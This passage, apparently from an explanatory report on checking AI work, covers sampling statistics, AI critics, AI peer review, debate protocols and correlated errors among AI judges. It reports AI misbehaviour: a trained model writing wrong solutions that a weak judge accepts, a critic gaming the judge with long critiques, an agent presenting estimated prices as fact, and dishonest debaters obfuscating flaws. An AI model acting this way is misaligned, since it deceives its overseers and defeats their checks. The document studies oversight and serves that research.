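Another response is to limit how much work reaches the reviewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends this for fields where anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easy. Open-source software is one such field. In a survey of reviewers for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% said that low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers were a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that if people read each submission to decide what to let in, they use up the time the limit was meant to save. A cap on submissions per person requires no reading, but it also turns away good work. Osmani would review a change only if it comes with a statement of its purpose and proof that somebody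 ran it, which moves some of the work back to the person submitting it.

### What a random sample can show

Checking a random sample catches few errors, but it is a good way to estimate how common they are. Suppose an AI system has processed 100,000 payments, and a reviewer checks 300 chosen at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of a clean sample would be

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰**

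If 1% of the payments were wrong, the chance of a clean sample would be about 5%. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1%. (For a clean sample of n items, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.) But 1% of 100,000 is 1,000, so a clean sample is still compatible with about 1,000 wrong payments. There may be far fewer, or none, but the sample can't establish that.

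Ruling out smaller numbers of errors takes much larger samples:

| If the 100,000 payments contain this many errors | Payments to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Sampling therefore gives little protection against rare, costly errors. Suppose 500 of the payments are wrong by $10 each, and ten send $1 million to the wrong account. The small errors cost $5,000 in total and the large ones $10 million. A sample of 300 will probably include one or two of the small errors, but has only a 3% chance of including a large one. The reviewer would correctly report that errors are uncommon and usually trivial, and the company would still lose $10 million.

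An easy solution for payments is to check every large one and sample the rest. Choosing what to check is harder for work like the email fix, where the dangerous item looks like the others.

Sampling is much better at detecting widespread problems than rare ones. Bodkin and colleagues propose using it to check whether researchers at AI companies still understand the work their AI systems produce. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause that work until they could. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has tried these audits yet, and the calculation assumes that failures are independent.

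All of these figures also assume that the checker makes no mistakes on the sampled items. If the checker catches only a share c of errors, a clean sample of n items limits the error rate to about

**3 / (n · c)**

If a check catches 60% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors are consistent with an error rate of up to 1.7%, or about 1,700 wrong payments. If it catches 30%, there could be up to about 3,300. The sample also has to come from the current version of the AI system.

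Sampling also takes reviewers' time. At five hours each, 300 thorough checks would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year. If a one-hour check catches 60% of errors and a five-hour check catches 95%, then 475 quick checks give the same limit on the error rate as 300 thorough ones, in less than a third of the time. But this works only if the quick check has some chance of catching every kind of error. If it always misses a particular kind, such as a payment with the right amount and a convincing but false invoice, the reviewer could use it on all 100,000 payments without finding one.

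## How much AI assistance extends human checking

A reviewer whose quick check always misses a convincing fake invoice might catch it if an AI system pointed out that the supplier's bank details had changed. Help like this can make a check faster, more thorough or both. But the reviewer still has to decide whether the AI system is right, and the system may miss the same errors the reviewer does.

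### Critiques of finished work

A critique lists possible errors for the checker to confirm or dismiss. This could help because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only files in a folder called "/safedir". The program only checks whether a file's path begins with "/safedir", so it would also open files in "/safedir-private". A reader could easily miss this error, but it is obvious once somebody points it out.

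Researchers at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To have known bugs to test against, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors then reviewed the programs, some with CriticGPT's comments and some without. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on a program.

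CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, and contractors using its comments caught about as many as it did. But CriticGPT also reported imaginary bugs and trivial faults much more often than contractors working alone, with contractors using its comments in between. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms.

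The researchers also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, they showed the critique to a person, who gave the answer a much lower rating in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, the rating was much lower in 6% of cases. The critiques evidently helped people find errors that others had missed, although some people may have believed a wrong critique. In the other 76% of cases, the person spent time on a critique that didn't reveal a serious problem.

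Newer models write much better critiques. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews on whether each was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About 26% of the issues they raised did not appear in any human review.

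The comparison is somewhat biased towards the AI reviewers. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer who makes only a few strong points will score better per point. Unlike the human reviewers, the AI reviewers often didn't know the usual methods of a subfield, lost track of material spread over several files, or exaggerated minor problems.

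Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in those papers, so the study couldn't measure a catch rate. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, got such a list by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting part of it. Some of the results were:

| AI reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
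| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | about 3,600, including duplicates |

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Its absence leaves open the possibility that they tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, but none of the systems raised this. People also have trouble noticing what is missing, as the experiment with unmarked letters showed. A list of what every paper should report might help by giving reviewers specific things to look for.

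Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the number of comments suggests how much work they could create. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors. Many of the other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak notes that models also report errors that don't exist. If a person needs three minutes to check each comment, GPT-5.5's would take about two and a half hours per paper. Checking every system's comments would take about 18 hours. (An AI model decided which comments matched the planted errors, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions, so the catch rates are approximate.)

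Anthropic has tested AI review on real errors rather than planted ones. It estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. People had missed all of these bugs, so one-third is a useful estimate of what AI review adds to human checking. However, Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, and the estimate assumes that people would have checked just as carefully if they had known an AI review would follow.

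### Showing the checker where to look

An assistant can also find the evidence for a claim and leave the decision to the checker. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on debt collection cases. If the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit, the court can rule for the debt collector by default, but only if the documents meet certain legal requirements.

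The Superior Court of Los Angeles checks up to 30,000 such requests a year. Its attorneys have to check more than a dozen requirements for each request, and spend about four minutes on it. The researchers examined 188 requests that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused them, 10% asked for too much money, and 32% had errors that the collector should have corrected first.

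The researchers built an assistant that marks whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the relevant sentence or table in the files. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. It helped most with requirements that took a lot of searching, where it reduced errors by up to 62%.

This is much better than the result for the freelancers who got research questions from the same model whose answers they were checking, probably because the court's evidence was somewhere in about 55 pages of files, so the assistant could replace a search with a quick comparison. The freelancers had to search the whole web and decide which pages were relevant.

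Even with the assistant, the court's attorneys probably wouldn't have enough time for thorough checks. The researchers' annotators needed 14.1 minutes per case. A 25.9% saving would still leave them needing more than ten minutes, over twice the four minutes the attorneys have. The attorneys might use those four minutes better with the assistant, but the study didn't test this because the students had more time.

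### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent that uses websites on someone's behalf may leave a long record of its actions, with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

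The researchers then designed an interface that listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the relevant screenshots. In the last study, each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
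| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small rise in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The paper's figures also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. They did slightly better overall with the new one only because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

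The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases, so a company would find it harder to tell which answers to send to a second reviewer. There were only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

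The ticks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. People in the second study also often accepted wrong answers because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable.

Participants liked the list of assumptions, and it might help users check the agent's work. A user can tell at once from the list that the agent wrongly assumed they live outside Washington state, which affects the aquarium's prices. Finding the same assumption in the full record would take much longer.

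### How debate is supposed to work

The methods so far rely on the checker to notice when the assistant is wrong. Debate gives a second AI system a reason to point out the assistant's errors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. One system gives an answer and another argues against it. They take turns responding to each other, and a judge who knows less than either decides who won. Developers then reward the winner in training.

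Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain how this could help someone review a large change to a program:

1. The first system writes the change.
2. The second says that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
3. The first goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
4. The second disputes one step, which uses code from a library.
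5. The first cites the library's documentation.
6. The second replies that the company uses a different version of the library.

The judge can now look up which version the company uses, without reading the rest of the change.

Debate could save the judge a lot of time. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, and each round of debate narrows the dispute to half of the remaining steps. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. If the argument contains a false step, the opponent will steer the debate towards it, and if every step is true, the opponent has no error to point to.

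Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more. Unlike the checker of an NP problem, the judge doesn't need a certificate, because the opposing debater has a reason to reveal any flaw. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent can always find the flaw.

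### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows what those numbers are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has such factors can choose a number X and claim separately that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and that it has none above X. An honest opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would need to know something about the factors to say which.

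The debate about the 1,024 steps could fail for the same reason. If one step is false and the opponent doesn't know which, the opponent has to guess which half to dispute in each of the ten rounds, and the chance of reaching the false step is one in 1,024. The judge will almost always see a true step, just as if the whole argument were sound. The honest opponent can still say there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a correct argument.

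A debater can make such an argument without knowing where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano suggest picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, but still has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and so on. Unless one of the claims turns out to be true, the debater ends up with many plausible false claims that can support almost any answer.

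Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of debate to deal with this. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. The estimator no longer has to find the false step. If neither side can find an argument's flaw, the estimator can give many of its claims low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show that any particular probability is wrong.

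In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. If a correct argument depends on 100 independent claims and the estimator rates each as 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. An argument with several independent lines of evidence would be less sensitive to such small doubts. The method therefore avoids some false acceptances by rejecting some correct arguments.

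The original proof illustrates how hard this kind of work is to check. In an earlier version of the paper, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed it. The theorem also can't show whether real language models would play the game as intended or whether human judges would decide reliably.

### How well people judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each had two possible answers. The debaters had three turns each, of at most 100 words. Other participants instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, sometimes the wrong one.

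| Share of correct answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's accuracy rose by 16 points to 57.6% after they saw a debate, and the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But they had started below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing at random, their accuracy would still have risen to 50% on average, which is about half of the improvement. The percentages imply that this group had 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% was better than guessing. Their final accuracy was higher than that of people who had a single adviser, but that difference could also be due to chance.

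The results were more encouraging when the researchers combined individual judges' answers into votes, and best when they gave confident judges more weight. After a debate, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so a company could use this threshold to accept some decisions and send most for further checking. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not make them more accurate.

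*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate made human judges more accurate, in this case on claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose by 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but by only 4.7% for sceptics, who were more often wrong to begin with.

Results for AI judges are mixed. In Carro's experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. The models probably already had the knowledge to answer many of the questions, so they had less to gain from a debate than people did.

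All of these experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems, with a weaker model that had no answer key as the judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

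The two-point improvement matters less than accuracy staying high afterward. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

But the critic can also learn to mislead the judge. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which may leave too little room to explain a complicated error. A human judge might have different weaknesses, and training could exploit those too.

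### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If one AI reviewer misses some errors, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of errors. If they do so independently, both miss only 9%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 30%, and the second adds nothing. In general, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is:

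**m² + ρ·m(1 − m)**

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product information for online shops. It found an average error correlation of 0.34 between models from different families and 0.53 between models from the same family. The table applies these correlations to the two reviewers, assuming that 20% of the incoming work is wrong and that neither reviewer rejects correct work.

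| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Errors both miss | Wrong share of the work both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 2.2% |
| 0.34 (different families) | 16% | 3.9% |
| 0.53 (same family) | 20% | 4.8% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 7.0% |

Of the work that one reviewer accepts, 7.0% is wrong. A second, independent approval would cut this share by more than two-thirds, but a second approval from a model in the same family would cut it by less than a third. Using a model from a different family helps, but the reviewers still aren't independent.

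Adding more AI reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

**n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

The average correlation between the nine model judges was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% expected from independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

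Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable interpretations. Some of the errors reported in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested a different kind of judging model, could also be reasonable. The paper examined 83 cases in which this model was confident but wrong according to the label. In 82 of them, the middle verdict from three language models was wrong in the same way. If some labels were mistaken, the models may have been right to agree. If the labels were right, even a different kind of model gives little protection against a shared error.

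AI judges may also share a tendency to approve. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes were false acceptances.

The AI reviewers' misses also overlapped on the planted errors in the psychology papers, even though combining the reviewers raised the number caught from 71 to 93 out of 100. If the misses had been independent, the reviewers would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. The combination still worked well because Litvak counted an error as caught if any reviewer mentioned it. A majority vote would have discarded errors that only one or two reviewers found. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors.

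It therefore makes sense to collect all the findings and have somebody check each one, if there is time to deal with the false alarms. Using varied reviewers also helps. Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to start with a false belief, then had groups of judges discuss debates. In groups of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. In groups of seven copies of one model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In the groups of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

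Giving reviewers different evidence can help more than choosing different models. Two AI reviewers who see only a spreadsheet on nurses' bonuses might both wrongly accept that 100 nurses stayed because of the money. A person who phones the hospital to ask what the 100 refers to would find the mistake. Running a test or checking the original records also helps, because neither depends on what the spreadsheet appears to show.

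### Who checks the assistant?

Every AI assistant is another source of mistakes. A person could ask a second AI system to check the first one's critique, as OSVerify does for mathematical proofs, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust the second system, and the same would be true of a third.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on contractors' ratings of its critiques, so it could in principle have learned to write convincing criticisms of correct code. Inserting bugs into the code reduced this risk, because the contractors who rated the critiques then knew at least one real error that a good critique should mention.

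Some researchers hope to supervise very capable AI through a chain, in which people oversee one system, that system oversees a slightly stronger one, and so on. If each link works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, a chain of five links works 59% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of oversight in games. Debate did best for a given difference in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but all four kinds succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

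The chain of checks can end when the assistant produces something that a person can verify without trusting the assistant. A highlighted sentence in a court file, an input that makes a program fail and the version number of a library all qualify. An AI reviewer's opinion that a staffing plan is unwise does not, although it may include a testable assumption. Checkers can therefore ask an assistant to attach such evidence to each criticism, and deal first with the criticisms that have it. They shouldn't assume that the rest are wrong, because some real errors are hard to demonstrate.

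An organisation can test how much an assistant helps reviewers by planting known errors in a sample of work, letting reviewers use the assistant on a random half, and comparing catch rates, false alarms and time spent between the two halves. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the test can't measure how often reviewers miss a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.
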